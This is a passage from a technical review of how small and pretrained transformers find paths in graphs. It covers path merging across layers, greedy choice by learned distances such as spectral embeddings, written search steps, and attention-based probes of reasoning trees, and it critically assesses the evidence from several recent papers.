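Connecting the start to the goal along a path of $d$ edges takes $1 + \lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ layers by doubling and $d + 1$ layers by chaining one edge at a time. For eight edges, that is four layers and nine layers. Six layers could cover 32 edges by doubling but only five by chaining.

These figures describe an ideal case, and formal constructions need more layers. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the first two layers set up the edge records and each node's neighbours, the last layer selects the next move, and only the layers in between double the reach, so the eight-edge path needs six layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can decide whether one node is reachable from another if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes $n$. Its construction uses $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, or 26 for the nine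 nodes here. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

There is some evidence that transformers can learn to join partial paths in parallel. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) trained causally masked transformers to repeat an induction head's lookup $k$ times in a row. The attention matrices matched the intermediate steps of a theoretical doubling construction, with jumps that grew exponentially from layer to layer. However, each point in that task has only one next step, so the model never has to choose a branch.

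### Rebuilding the computation from perturbed weights

To test for path merging on graphs with branches, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* needed a way to recover what a trained model does without assuming an algorithm in advance. Its method changes attention weights one at a time and keeps those that matter:

1. Run the model on one input and record its internal vectors, attention weights and logits.
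2. In the last layer, take each weight in the final token's row, set it to 0 and recompute the logit of the model's original answer. Separately, raise the weight to the largest value in the row, rescale the row and recompute. If either change lowers the logit by more than 0.4, mark the weight as important.
3. Make the same two changes to every weight in the earlier layers. Mark a weight as important if changing it lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4 or clearly alters one of the important weights in the last layer.
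4. Find out why each important weight is high or low. Replace a node's name with an unused one, or blank out the position information of one token, and check whether the match between query and key changes. Keep the earlier attention patterns fixed in the meantime.
5. Work up from layer 1 and keep each attention operation only if earlier operations have supplied the information it relies on. Then discard those that do not connect to the answer.

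The method raises weights as well as removing them because a small weight can carry information. It produces a separate graph of operations for each input. The researchers then classified the operations as path merges or as copies from nodes reachable from the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the correct path, an unbroken sequence of merges led from its token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer.

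The researchers applied this analysis to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead. The models had six layers with one head each and no causal mask. Path merging explained almost all the inputs for the trained models. As a control, the researchers ran the same analysis on a model with random weights and did not find path merging.

The untrained control shows that the method doesn't find path merging in every model. But it is a lenient comparison, because an untrained model can't solve the task at all. A trained model known to use a different algorithm would have been a stricter test. The criterion is also broad enough that a model adding one edge per layer would probably meet it, since adding a single edge to a long route still counts as a merge. The paper acknowledges that the analysis could miss other strategies the model uses at the same time, because it discards operations that don't fit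 path merging.

The models merge paths, but they don't double their reach at every opportunity. The researchers call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and they found that the proportion of maximal merges was notably below 1. Their explanation is that the models don't need to double their reach every time. By the count above, six layers could cover 32 steps, and the training graphs required at most 20. This spare capacity may also explain why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but failed on anything longer.

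The method requires too much compute for large models. The number of forward passes grows with the number of layers, the square of the prompt length, and the number of features tested. A six-layer model with 128-token prompts needs about 98,000 passes per input for each feature.

### Larger graphs and larger models

The task became harder for the models to learn as the graphs grew, even though an algorithm that doubles its reach should cope easily with bigger graphs. In one experiment, the researchers trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing maximum size, with 14 random starting points for each size. The paper counts a run as having learned the task if it reaches at least 99.5% training accuracy. After 236 million examples, the share of runs that had done so fell almost to zero for the largest graphs.

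They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the number of parameters. Larger models settled sooner on a partial solution, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to find the full one. Models with a causal mask and rotary position embeddings, which are common in current language models, had the same difficulties.

Letting the model write out its search helped, but learning still slowed as graphs grew. At every graph size tested, a three-layer network learned to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing out. Larger models needed fewer examples, but they had no advantage when the computation spent on each example was counted.

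*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* concludes that increasing scale will not lead to robust search, though it allows that much larger models might behave differently. Its experiments support a narrower claim about small networks trained from scratch on graph search. They provide little evidence about models that learned other skills in pretraining or that learn from a different sequence of examples.

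A later paper that cites this result blames the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes, but they got almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains completely right. They had learned to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours.

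Ye and colleagues attribute this to graphs that exceed what the network can compute. For a simplified transformer with non-negative weights, they prove that $L$ layers can handle connections up to $3^L$ steps long but no longer, so the limit for two layers is nine steps. The factor is three instead of two because a node can attend to any node whose set overlaps with its own. If each set extends $k$ steps, the other node may be $2k$ steps away, and its set extends another $k$, for a total of $3k$. This works in an undirected graph but can fail in a directed one, where two nodes can both lead to a third without either being able to reach the other.

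When a training graph contains a connected pair further apart than the limit, the correct algorithm gives the wrong answer, and the guess based on neighbours reduces the loss. On graphs with separate parts, the guess increases the loss because it connects nodes that have no path between them. The balance between these two kinds of graph decides whether the model learns the algorithm or the guess. When Ye and colleagues removed every graph with a connection longer than nine steps, a standard two-layer transformer solved the two-chain graphs. But training data can also be too easy. One-layer models, whose limit is three steps, did best when training included connections of exactly three steps, and those trained only on connections of up to two steps failed on chains that required three.

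This explains only part of the difficulty with larger graphs. The models that Ye and colleagues studied fitted their training data but failed on unfamiliar graphs, whereas those in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* often failed to fit even the training data. Their searches weren't obviously too long for the network, either. In a 31-node graph, the lookahead can't exceed 15, because the correct path and the wrong branch must divide 30 nodes between them, and five layers could cover that distance by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths they join. As with the star graphs of Xu and colleagues, the networks seem able to represent a solution that training fails to find.

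### Tree-shaped attention in state tracking

The evidence so far comes from models trained only on graphs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found language models combining partial results in a similar way on a task without a graph. The model reads a sequence of instructions, each of which rearranges three or five objects, and must give the arrangement after every instruction. The main experiments fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, on sequences of 100 instructions.

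Any two neighbouring rearrangements can be combined into one regardless of where the objects started. Given four instructions $a_0a_1a_2a_3$, the model can therefore compute $(a_0a_1)$ and $(a_2a_3)$ in the same layer and join them in the next. After $\ell$ layers, a position can hold the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ instructions, so seven layers would be enough for 100. This resembles path merging, with each instruction as an edge, but it is easier in one respect because the order of the prompt already determines which pieces are adjacent.

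Some of the trained models behaved as this "associative algorithm" predicts. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar procedure for the rest. Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model applied the instructions one at a time across its layers.

In the associative models, the attention patterns formed a tree. The final position drew on a few widely spaced positions in the layer below, each of which drew on closer ones in the layer below that. Attention in the full network is too dense to plot legibly, so Li and colleagues drew a line from one position to another only under these conditions:

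- At least one head gave the earlier position a weight above 0.95.
- The earlier position was among the three that the later one attended to most.
- The later position was among the ten that attended most to the earlier one.

They also kept only the lines that connected, directly or through other positions, to the final position in the last layer.

These rules make a branching picture likely, whatever the model computes. Within one head, at most one position can have a weight above 0.95, so each position keeps only a few incoming lines, and tracing them back from a single point tends to produce branches. The spacing is more informative because it widens in later layers, as the algorithm predicts, and the rules do not impose this. Li and colleagues describe the tree as not entirely clean. It has redundant and crossing lines, possibly because several trees overlap, some of them serving the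 predictions at earlier positions. They show the tree for three prompts.

Stronger evidence comes from deleting the model's internal vectors one position at a time. In early layers, deleting almost any of them damaged the answer. In later layers, the positions that mattered were increasingly far apart, and near the end no single position mattered. This test doesn't depend on the thresholds used for the drawing. Li and colleagues still caution that the associative algorithm would produce such results, but the results don't prove that the model uses it.

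### How much of the search the final position shows

Researchers often present attention as a heat map of what the final position attends to in each layer. Such a map can show the entire search if the model chains backward only at that position, but it shows much less if other positions do part of the search.

If the final position in the eight-edge path represents node 0, then under perfect doubling it attends to node 1 in layer 2, node 2 in layer 3 and node 4 in layer 4. The model still uses nodes 3, 5, 6 and 7, although the heat map shows no attention to them from node 0. Node 2 merges with node 3, and node 4 collects the rest of the route from nodes 5 and 6. Connecting node 0 to node 8 takes eight edge readings in layer 1 and seven merges in the layers above. Only four of these 15 operations happen at node 0, and the other 11 appear only in the rows of other positions.

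In the tree model's last two layers, the final position may attend to a comma that holds half of the route. Path share would count this as attention off the path, so the measure could fall just as the model completes its search. The comma could also be mistaken for an attention sink. Brinkmann and colleagues identified which registers mattered by blocking the final position's attention to them in the last two layers and checking whether the prediction changed.

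Merging at other positions might also explain how the models trained by Xu and colleagues solved star graphs with two chains even though the final token's attention showed no trace of the path. To look for such merging, a researcher would have to find which positions the final token draws on in the last layer, then which positions those attended to in the layer before, and so on back to the edges.

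## Attention that stays on the current node and the goal

Attention can also follow the correct path in a model that neither chains backward through its layers nor merges partial paths. In several small models, the heads attend to the node the model has just written and to the goal. As the model writes each node, attention moves along the path, so it visits every node in order over the whole answer but falls only on the latest node and the goal in any one prediction.

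To choose the next node from only the current node and the goal, the model needs a stored measure of how close each candidate is to the goal. It can learn that measure during training if every prompt uses the same graph, but has to compute it from the prompt if the graph changes between prompts.

### A fixed graph stored in the weights

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on a single 200-node directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. The prompt contains only the goal and the start. The training data include every edge, so the model can store the graph in its weights. The test uses pairs of start and goal that were absent from training.

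To study the mechanism, Khona and colleagues reduced the model to one attention layer with a single head and no feed-forward network. This model attended mostly to the goal and the current node. A similar model that had learned the graph of the running example would attend to F and A when it writes B, to F and B when it writes D, and to F and D when it writes F. In an attention map, the goal would appear as a fixed column and the current node as a diagonal that advances with the answer.

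The researchers then tested whether these two tokens are enough. They multiplied the goal and the current node by the head's value matrix, added the two results, and chose the node whose embedding had the largest inner product with the sum:

$$\text{next} = \arg\max_k \; e_k \cdot (v_{\text{goal}} + v_{\text{current}})$$

On 500 held-out pairs, this rule was 99.8% accurate and the full model was 99.6% accurate. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the rule and the model produced identical routes more than 75% of the time. The rule gives both tokens equal weight, so the exact attention weights seem to matter little.

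The current-node term limits the choice to that node's children, and the goal term ranks them. Khona and colleagues give a rough probabilistic argument for this. If all the children are equally likely in advance, the best choice is the one from which the goal is most likely to follow. If that likelihood falls with distance, the best choice is the child nearest the goal. In the trained model, the inner product between the goal's value vector and a candidate's embedding falls as the average path between them gets longer, which fits this argument. This would also explain why the model prefers short routes.

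The model has only one attention layer and the prompt contains no edges, so the model cannot search across layers. Path share is useless here too, because even uniform attention would score close to 1. As long as the answer so far is correct, every token in the prompt is on the route, apart from a few markers.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, analyse a simplified one-layer model in which they set the attention by hand. Every position gives all its weight to the goal. The current node affects the prediction through the feed-forward part, which here is a single matrix $W^M$, so the score of candidate $k$ is

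$$\text{logit}(k) = W^M_{\text{current},\,k} + W^V_{\text{goal},\,k}$$

Training pushes $W^M$ toward a table of the edges and $W^V$ toward a table of the nodes from which each goal is reachable. The model doesn't need distances to find a path in a DAG. If it always moves to a child from which the goal is reachable, it will eventually reach the goal, because a DAG has no cycles.

The second table is incomplete, however, because ordinary next-token training fills in only the connections that appear in training routes. Zhong and colleagues show the effect in a one-layer transformer with learned attention, trained on 100-node graphs. Its accuracy depended on how closely the test pair resembled something in the training data:

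| What training routes to the same goal had included | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The start itself, as a later node | 92.6% |
| A child of the start, but not the start | 86.6% |
| Only a node two steps from the start | 63.8% |
| None of these | 30.8% |

The sharp decline in accuracy suggests that the model looks up stored connections rather than searching through the edges. All the edges were in the training data, so a model that searched through them should not lose this much accuracy.

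Training the model to predict two nodes ahead fills some of the gaps. The best such variant raised the third figure to 72.6%. In the simplified model, Zhong and colleagues found the added connections in $W^V$. Connections that the second prediction should in theory add had an average weight of 0.34, compared with 0.63 for connections seen in training and about zero for the rest. The model stored more connections while its attention stayed on the goal, so its attention pattern would look the same before and after.

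### Distances between the edges of a new graph

Stored tables do not help with an unfamiliar graph. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained transformers to find shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of three to ten nodes, with the edges listed in the prompt. All test graphs were new. One-layer models failed, but two-layer models reached 99.42% accuracy. The model can reach the goal from every node in these graphs, so it needs some measure of distance to choose between neighbours.

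A marker token follows each edge in the prompt, and the model uses it to represent that edge. Cohen and colleagues found that one head in the second layer attends to the markers of edges containing the current node, and another attends to the markers of edges containing the goal. They rescaled the attention weights so that the largest in each sample was 1, then averaged them at the start of routes with at least four nodes. In the four-head model, the first head's weights averaged 0.75 on edges containing the current node and 0.03 on other edges. The second head's weights averaged 0.87 on edges containing the goal and 0.04 on other edges. One-head models also learned the task, so the task doesn't require two heads.

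In an undirected version of the running example, these heads would attend to A-B, A-C and D-F when the current node is A. They would largely skip B-D, the middle of the route, and the first head would attend to both A-B and the wrong edge, A-C, so the attention pattern doesn't show which edge the model will choose. The choice depends on what the first layer has stored at the markers.

Cohen and colleagues compare the stored vectors with a *spectral embedding of the line graph*. The line graph turns each edge of the original graph into a point and links two points if their edges share a node. In the running example, it is a simple chain: E-G, C-E, A-C, A-B, B-D, D-F. A spectral embedding then gives every point coordinates, chosen so that well-connected points tend to lie close together. The coordinates come from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian,

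$$\bar{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1/\sqrt{\deg(i)\deg(j)} & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ are linked} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\deg(i)$ is the number of links at point $i$. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per point, that the matrix only rescales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. In a connected graph the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the eigenvector of the next smallest, called the Fiedler vector, supplies the first coordinate. Later eigenvectors add more coordinates. For the running example, the Fiedler vector is

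| E-G | C-E | A-C | A-B | B-D | D-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.447 | 0.512 | 0.195 | −0.195 | −0.512 | −0.447 |

Cohen and colleagues built an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, from these ideas. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the goal, finds the closest pair, and moves along the edge in that pair that touches the current node. At A, the edge A-B is about 0.25 from D-F and A-C is about 0.64 away, so the algorithm moves to B. At B, the edge B-D is about 0.06 from D-F, so it moves to D and then along D-F to F. Each move is greedy, meaning that the algorithm takes the best-looking option at that point without planning the whole route.

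The causal mask prevents the vectors at the edge markers from depending on the start and goal, which come later in the prompt. The first layer therefore has to build something like a map that works for any start and goal, which the second layer then uses.

Distances between the model's edge vectors matched distances in the spectral embedding. The cosine similarity, for which 1 is a perfect match, was 0.93, 0.91 and 0.91 for models with one, two and four heads, and 0.83 for eight heads. These figures use averages over 100 versions of each graph with shuffled edges and renamed nodes. The model has to answer from a single version, in which each marker has information only about the edges listed so far, so the map it uses may be rougher. A map based on plain step counts would probably resemble the spectral one too, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

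The extracted algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, almost the same as the model's 99.42%, but the two figures measure different things. The Fiedler vector alone was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs. For others, the researchers increased the number of eigenvectors until the algorithm succeeded, while the model had no comparable retries. The 99.32% result shows that spectral distances nearly always lead to a shortest path for some number of eigenvectors. It doesn't show that a fixed version of the algorithm would match the model, or that the two would fail on the same graphs. Khona and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they compared individual routes.

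Cohen and colleagues also predicted from their account that a model would need vectors with at least 45 entries to represent the full line graph of a ten-node graph, which can have 45 edges. A model with 32-entry vectors failed, and one with 64-entry vectors succeeded. When the researchers limited the graphs to 25 edges, the smaller model learned the task too. These results fit the spectral account, but any method that needs a separate direction for each edge would have the same limit.

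### Written steps in place of layers

The models described so far write only the route. A model allowed to write more can search without a layer for each step. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn to search this way through training.

In their simpler task, the model writes the path from a leaf of a tree back to the root. Each edge enters as one vector with two halves, the parent's embedding above the child's. If $x$ is the embedding of the current node and $y_j$ is that of the child in edge $j$, the head gives the edge the score

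$$y_j^\top B x$$

where $B$ is a matrix the model learns. A good $B$ gives a high score when the child is the current node and a low score otherwise. In the running example, the model starts with F, attends to D-F and writes that edge. The parent D then becomes the current node, and the same head finds B-D and then A-B.

Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such a $B$. Training starts with all entries of $B$ at zero, so attention is uniform. The score for a match between identical nodes then keeps growing while the other scores stay small, so attention becomes sharper. The learned rule also works on trees that were not in the training data.

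The proof relies on strong assumptions. The node embeddings are orthonormal, so no node's vector overlaps with another's. All training trees are perfect binary trees of the same depth, and training uses the exact average error over all of them. The matrices that determine what the head writes are fixed in advance, so only the attention rule is learned. In the experiments, training on random batches of trees was enough, and the model also handled trees of other shapes.

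A transformer needs fewer layers when it writes down its steps, because each lookup needs the result of the previous one. In the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, that result is available only in the next layer, so climbing each edge takes a layer. When a model writes the result down, it goes back into the input, where the same layer can use it for the next lookup, though this makes the answer longer. Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer network succeeded for the same reason when it wrote the path from leaf to root. It received each edge as two separate tokens, so it needed a layer to join them, whereas Yang and colleagues supply each edge already joined.

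The one-layer model produces the path from root to leaf by first writing it backward and then reversing it. One head follows the path, and a second writes a marker that shows which stage the model is in. For the running example, this takes six steps, three up and three down. During the second half, the model copies from the path it has already written, and attention moves from A toward F along the correct route. A reader who saw only that half might mistake it for a forward search.

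Ma and Sojoudi extend the theory to general directed graphs, where a node can have several parents, so following parents is not enough. Their model writes out a depth-first search. In the running example, it might write C, E, G, E, C, A, B, D, F after the start A. One head gives a high score to unvisited children of the current node. A second gives a lower score to the node the model came from, so the model backs out only when no unvisited child is left. The attention here covers the wrong branch as well as the right one.

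They prove that training can produce this behaviour in a two-layer transformer, and that the trained model generalises to every graph of the same size. The proof again relies on restrictive assumptions. The first layer is fixed, and training adjusts only where the two heads in the second layer attend. All training examples are renamed copies of one small graph. The second layer also uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so its weights, unlike those in an ordinary attention map, need not be positive or sum to 1.

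A model that writes out its steps still needs some depth. Ma and Sojoudi prove that on graphs with $N$ nodes and many edges, a one-layer model needs a size of at least order $N^2$ even to name the child of a node with one outgoing edge. Size here means heads times vector width times bits of precision. The source and child of an edge are separate tokens, so a single layer would have to deliver information about nearly all the edges to the final position at once. If a first layer joins each source with its child, a size of order $N \log N$ is enough for the whole search.

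### Stepwise search or greedy choice by distance

When a model writes out its search, the reader can check the steps. The attention pattern is ambiguous when it writes only the route from start to goal. In both of the following accounts, attention advances along the route as the answer grows:

| | Stepwise search within each prediction | Greedy choice by learned distance |
|---|---|---|
| How the model picks the next node | It connects the current node to the goal edge by edge, over several layers | It compares the current node's options by their stored distance to the goal |
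| Attention before the first written step | Edges in the middle of the route, at the final position or elsewhere | The current node or its edges, and the goal or its edges |
| Likely errors | Routes too long for the available layers | Routes with a rival of nearly the same length |

The errors that Cohen and colleagues report fit the second account. Their models had trouble mainly when many other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest one, and longer routes were not consistently harder. The order in which the models learned also fits. They first learned routes of a single edge, and then accuracy on all longer routes rose together. By contrast, Maltoni and Ferrara's tree model became accurate near the goal well before it became accurate further away.

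The small number of layers is weaker evidence. Backward chaining could not cover nine edges in two layers, but merging might. In the simplified setting of Ye and colleagues, two layers of merging can connect nodes up to nine steps apart in an undirected graph, the longest possible route between ten nodes.

Intervening on the middle of the route would separate the accounts more clearly. With the model at A in the running example, a researcher could replace the vector at B-D after the first layer with one from another graph and leave the vectors at A-B, A-C and D-F unchanged. If later layers still have to connect A-B to D-F through B-D, the change should disrupt the choice of B. If the vectors at the two ends already contain the distances, the model should still write B.

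The reverse test would leave B-D alone and move the vector at A-C closer to the one at D-F. A model that chooses by distance should then write C, even though the graph has not changed. Cohen and colleagues report neither test. A deeper model would require repeating the first test at each layer, because path merging can also store long connections at individual nodes. The layer at which the middle of the path no longer affects the model's choice would show when the model has finished connecting the two ends.

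### When a model stops needing the moves behind its map

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) used a similar layer-by-layer test to study grid navigation in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. They trained three models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Each prompt describes a walk on a four-by-four grid as a series of place names and directions, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef". The names are random, so the model has to work out the layout from the moves. The first model learned to continue random walks and had no goal. The second learned to find shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every place exactly once. The third was a copy of the second, trained further with random walks as context.

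Baumgartner and colleagues gave the random-walk model loops to complete, in which the correct answer is the place where the walk began. While the model processed each loop, they set the vectors of all earlier direction tokens to zero at the input to a chosen layer. On loops of four to twelve moves, the model's accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers, but 100% when they did it at layer 8 or later. By then, the model no longer needed the directions because it had stored the position elsewhere. A linear probe supports this, since it read a place's grid coordinates most accurately at layer 8.

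For loops of two moves, which go somewhere and straight back, accuracy had already returned to 100% when the deletion came at layer 2. Several heads in layer 1 attend from the latest direction to the place before the current one, which is the answer in a two-move loop. The model can therefore solve these loops without a map.

The shortest-path models' accuracy recovered gradually as the deletion moved to later layers, and Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that these models keep relying on the direction tokens throughout the network. Extra training on random walks did not change this. The extra training did help the third model with larger grids, but on a five-by-five grid that model solved only 28.6% of the problems whose start and goal were further apart than any in training.

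Training a model to find routes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will build a self-sufficient map. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the random-walk model completed loops in this test while the others found shortest paths. Finding a shortest path requires choosing among several moves, so a model may need the directions for longer on that task even if it has a map.

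## What attention shows in pretrained language models

Researchers can trace a path through a small model's attention partly because the model does only one task, often with a single head per layer. A model pretrained on ordinary text has hundreds of heads, most of them unrelated to a graph in the prompt. Its attention can still reflect the structure of a reasoning problem, and changing that attention can change its answers. There is much less evidence that such models search for a route in any of the ways described so far.

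### Recovering a reasoning tree from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, made an early attempt to find multi-step reasoning in the attention of pretrained models. They describe the solution to each problem as a reasoning tree, whose leaves are the pieces of information needed first and whose root is the last step before the answer. Their method, MechanisticProbe, tests whether a simple classifier can reconstruct this tree from the model's attention weights.

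Hou and colleagues applied it to three tasks. In the first, GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. The leaves of the tree are the k smallest numbers, and the root is the k-th smallest. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 for each value of k. In the other two tasks, LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules (the ProofWriter dataset) and answer school science questions (the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC). They gave LLaMA four solved examples in the prompt and also fine-tuned a version of it on ProofWriter.

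A prompt of 100 tokens gives LLaMA about ten million attention weights, far too many for a simple classifier. Hou and colleagues reduce them in four steps:

1. Keep only the attention from the last token or, for LLaMA, from the question.
2. Average the weights over all the heads in a layer.
3. For LLaMA, combine the weights on the tokens of each statement into one number.
4. For LLaMA, discard layers whose attention the model can do without. On ProofWriter, removing the attention from 13 of the 32 layers cost the prompted model about 2% of its accuracy.

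This leaves 12 numbers, one per layer, for each entry in GPT-2's list, and 19 for each statement that the prompted LLaMA reads in ProofWriter.

The classifier labels a new case by looking at the labelled cases most similar to it. It decides whether a statement belongs to the tree and, if so, at what height. Hou and colleagues chose such a simple method so that the classifier could not learn to solve the problem itself. They also ran it on the attention of a model with random weights and rescaled each score:

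$$S = \frac{F_{\text{model}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score averaged over the possible labels. An $S$ of 0 means that the trained model's attention is no more informative than that of a model with random weights, and 1 means perfect recovery. For k = 2, the classifier picked out the relevant numbers with an F1 of 0.968 from the fine-tuned GPT-2's attention and 0.486 from the random model's, so $S$ is 0.94.

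| k | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Selection score, before → after | Height score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 0.06 → 0.94 | 0.21 → 0.98 |
| 4 | 94.9% | 0.21 → 0.88 | 0.08 → 0.93 |
| 8 | 91.3% | 0.22 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.94 |

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 could not do the task. Afterwards, the last token attended to the k smallest numbers in the lower layers and to the answer in the upper ones. The height score stayed low until layer 10 of 12. Attention narrowed over the layers, but the tree has only one step. The model has to find a group of candidates and pick one, whereas in a path task each lookup determines the next.

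The results for LLaMA are less uniform:

| Task | Version | Accuracy | Selection score | Height score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | Prompted | 95.1% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| ProofWriter, 4 statements | Fine-tuned | 100% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | Prompted | 86.1% | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| ProofWriter, 24 statements | Fine-tuned | 100% | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| ARC, trees of depth 1 | Prompted | 56.3% | 0.97 | 0.62 |

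With 24 statements, the fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, but its averaged attention barely showed which statements it needed. On ARC, the model got nearly half the questions wrong, even though its attention identified the relevant statements almost perfectly.

The height scores on ProofWriter are high throughout, but they may have a simpler explanation than reasoning. In the trees that Hou and colleagues kept, the leaves are facts such as "Erin is cold" and the step above them is a rule beginning with "if". A pretrained model could attend differently to facts and rules because they are different kinds of sentence, and the classifier would then get the heights right. Comparing the model with one that has random weights doesn't rule this out, because a random network hasn't learned to distinguish sentence types.

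Hou and colleagues left out deeper ProofWriter trees because those problems have more than one valid solution. Suppose Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white. A model can derive that Erin is rough and then that she is white, or it can first combine the two rules into "cold people are white". The first method corresponds to one-edge chaining and the second to path merging. The excluded problems are the ones that could have shown which method LLaMA uses.

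### How the recovered tree relates to the answer

Hou and colleagues removed attention heads from GPT-2 to test their causal effect on accuracy. Some heads attend to numbers of a particular rank, wherever they appear in the list, while others attend to particular places in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most selective for rank sharply reduced accuracy, but removing the 40% most selective for place made little difference.

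GPT-2 therefore depends on the heads that respond to rank. But removing a head deletes all of its output, and any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need heads sensitive to size, so the experiment doesn't show that the model works through the tree in order.

The evidence for LLaMA is correlational. Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 ProofWriter problems and compared the prompted model's accuracy on each sample with its probing scores. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score. Extra statements make a problem harder and tend to lower both probing scores, so some of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty.

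They also tested robustness by negating one irrelevant statement in each problem, which should leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. Answers were thus more stable when attention matched the tree, though the same difference in difficulty could also contribute.

On a harder version of the number task, with lists of 64 numbers and k as high as 32, GPT-2's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 15%. The selection score stayed above 0.30, but the height score dropped to zero at around k = 20. The model could still roughly locate the smallest numbers after it could no longer choose among them, a failure that a measure like path share would miss.

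### Planning tokens on star graphs

In *Semformer*, Yin, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 large on star graphs, a setup closer to the path experiments. GPT-2 large is one of the models that Bachmann and Nagarajan found to choose the first step at random. Yin and colleagues inserted four "planning tokens" between the prompt and the answer. During training, a second network compressed the correct route into a few short vectors, and GPT-2 had to predict those vectors at the planning tokens. At test time, they removed the second network and kept the planning tokens.

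A comparison model was trained with the same number of "pause tokens", which give it extra positions to compute with but no extra training signal. The table shows how often each model produced the correct route.

| Chains | Nodes on each path, including the start | Pause tokens | Planning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 30 | 19.7% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 20 | 9.7% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 10 | 4.8% | 99.9% |

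With pause tokens, the model did no better than guessing a chain, so extra room for computation was not enough.

Yin and colleagues then compared the attention of the two models on graphs with five chains and five-node paths, averaging over all heads in each layer. In layer 28 of the successful model, the planning tokens attended to the correct path, and the answer tokens attended to the planning tokens. In the other model, the pause tokens did not attend selectively to the correct path, and the answer tokens attended little to the pause tokens.

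The planning tokens hold information about a route, like the register tokens in the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues. However, the training objective requires the planning tokens to represent the answer, which encourages attention to the correct path whether or not the search happens at those tokens. Layer 28 is also late in the network, so the model could have identified the correct chain in an earlier layer at other positions. The comparison shows that attention to the path correlates with success. Testing whether that attention causes success would require blocking the planning tokens' attention to the path in layer 28 and checking whether the model still chose the correct chain.

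GPT-2 large also learned this task from 200,000 graphs of a single shape, so it is more like the small path models than one might expect of a pretrained model. A model trained on graphs with 20 chains and ten-node paths reached 60.2% accuracy on graphs with 21 chains, 22.1% with 23 and 2.8% with 25.

### Graph structure in general-purpose models

*SLASH the Sink* examines five general-purpose language models that have had no special training on graphs. The models come from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and have 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some heads in their intermediate layers produce a "sawtooth" pattern that matches part of the graph's structure.

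The researchers list all edges from the same source node together to make the pattern visible. The running example becomes (A,B) (A,C) (B,D) (C,E) (D,F) (E,G). They then mark every pair of tokens that belong to edges with the same source. A head matches this target if tokens in A-C attend to those in A-B, while tokens in B-D attend only to one another. An attention map then has a sawtooth shape, because attention reaches back to the start of the current group and starts again at the next group.

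This pattern collects the neighbours of each node, which would be useful for many graph problems, but it doesn't trace a route. The correct path in the running example uses the edges A-B, B-D and D-F, which all have different sources, so the target pattern doesn't connect them to each other. Even a head that matched the pattern perfectly would do nothing to link A to F.

To find matching heads, the researchers first discard those with very simple attention patterns. For each remaining head, they keep only the strongest weights, as many as there are marked pairs in the target, and fill small gaps between them. The score is

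$$C = (1 - E_{\text{in}})(1 - E_{\text{out}})$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the proportion of the target area that the head leaves empty and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the proportion of the area outside that it fills. A head that covered 80% of the target and 10% of the rest would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The intervention takes weight from the attention sink, which here is the first token, and distributes it over the other tokens in proportion to what they already have. If the sink has weight $\alpha_0$, its new weight is $\gamma\alpha_0$, and every other weight becomes

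$$\alpha'_j = \alpha_j\left(1 + \frac{(1-\gamma)\alpha_0}{1-\alpha_0}\right)$$

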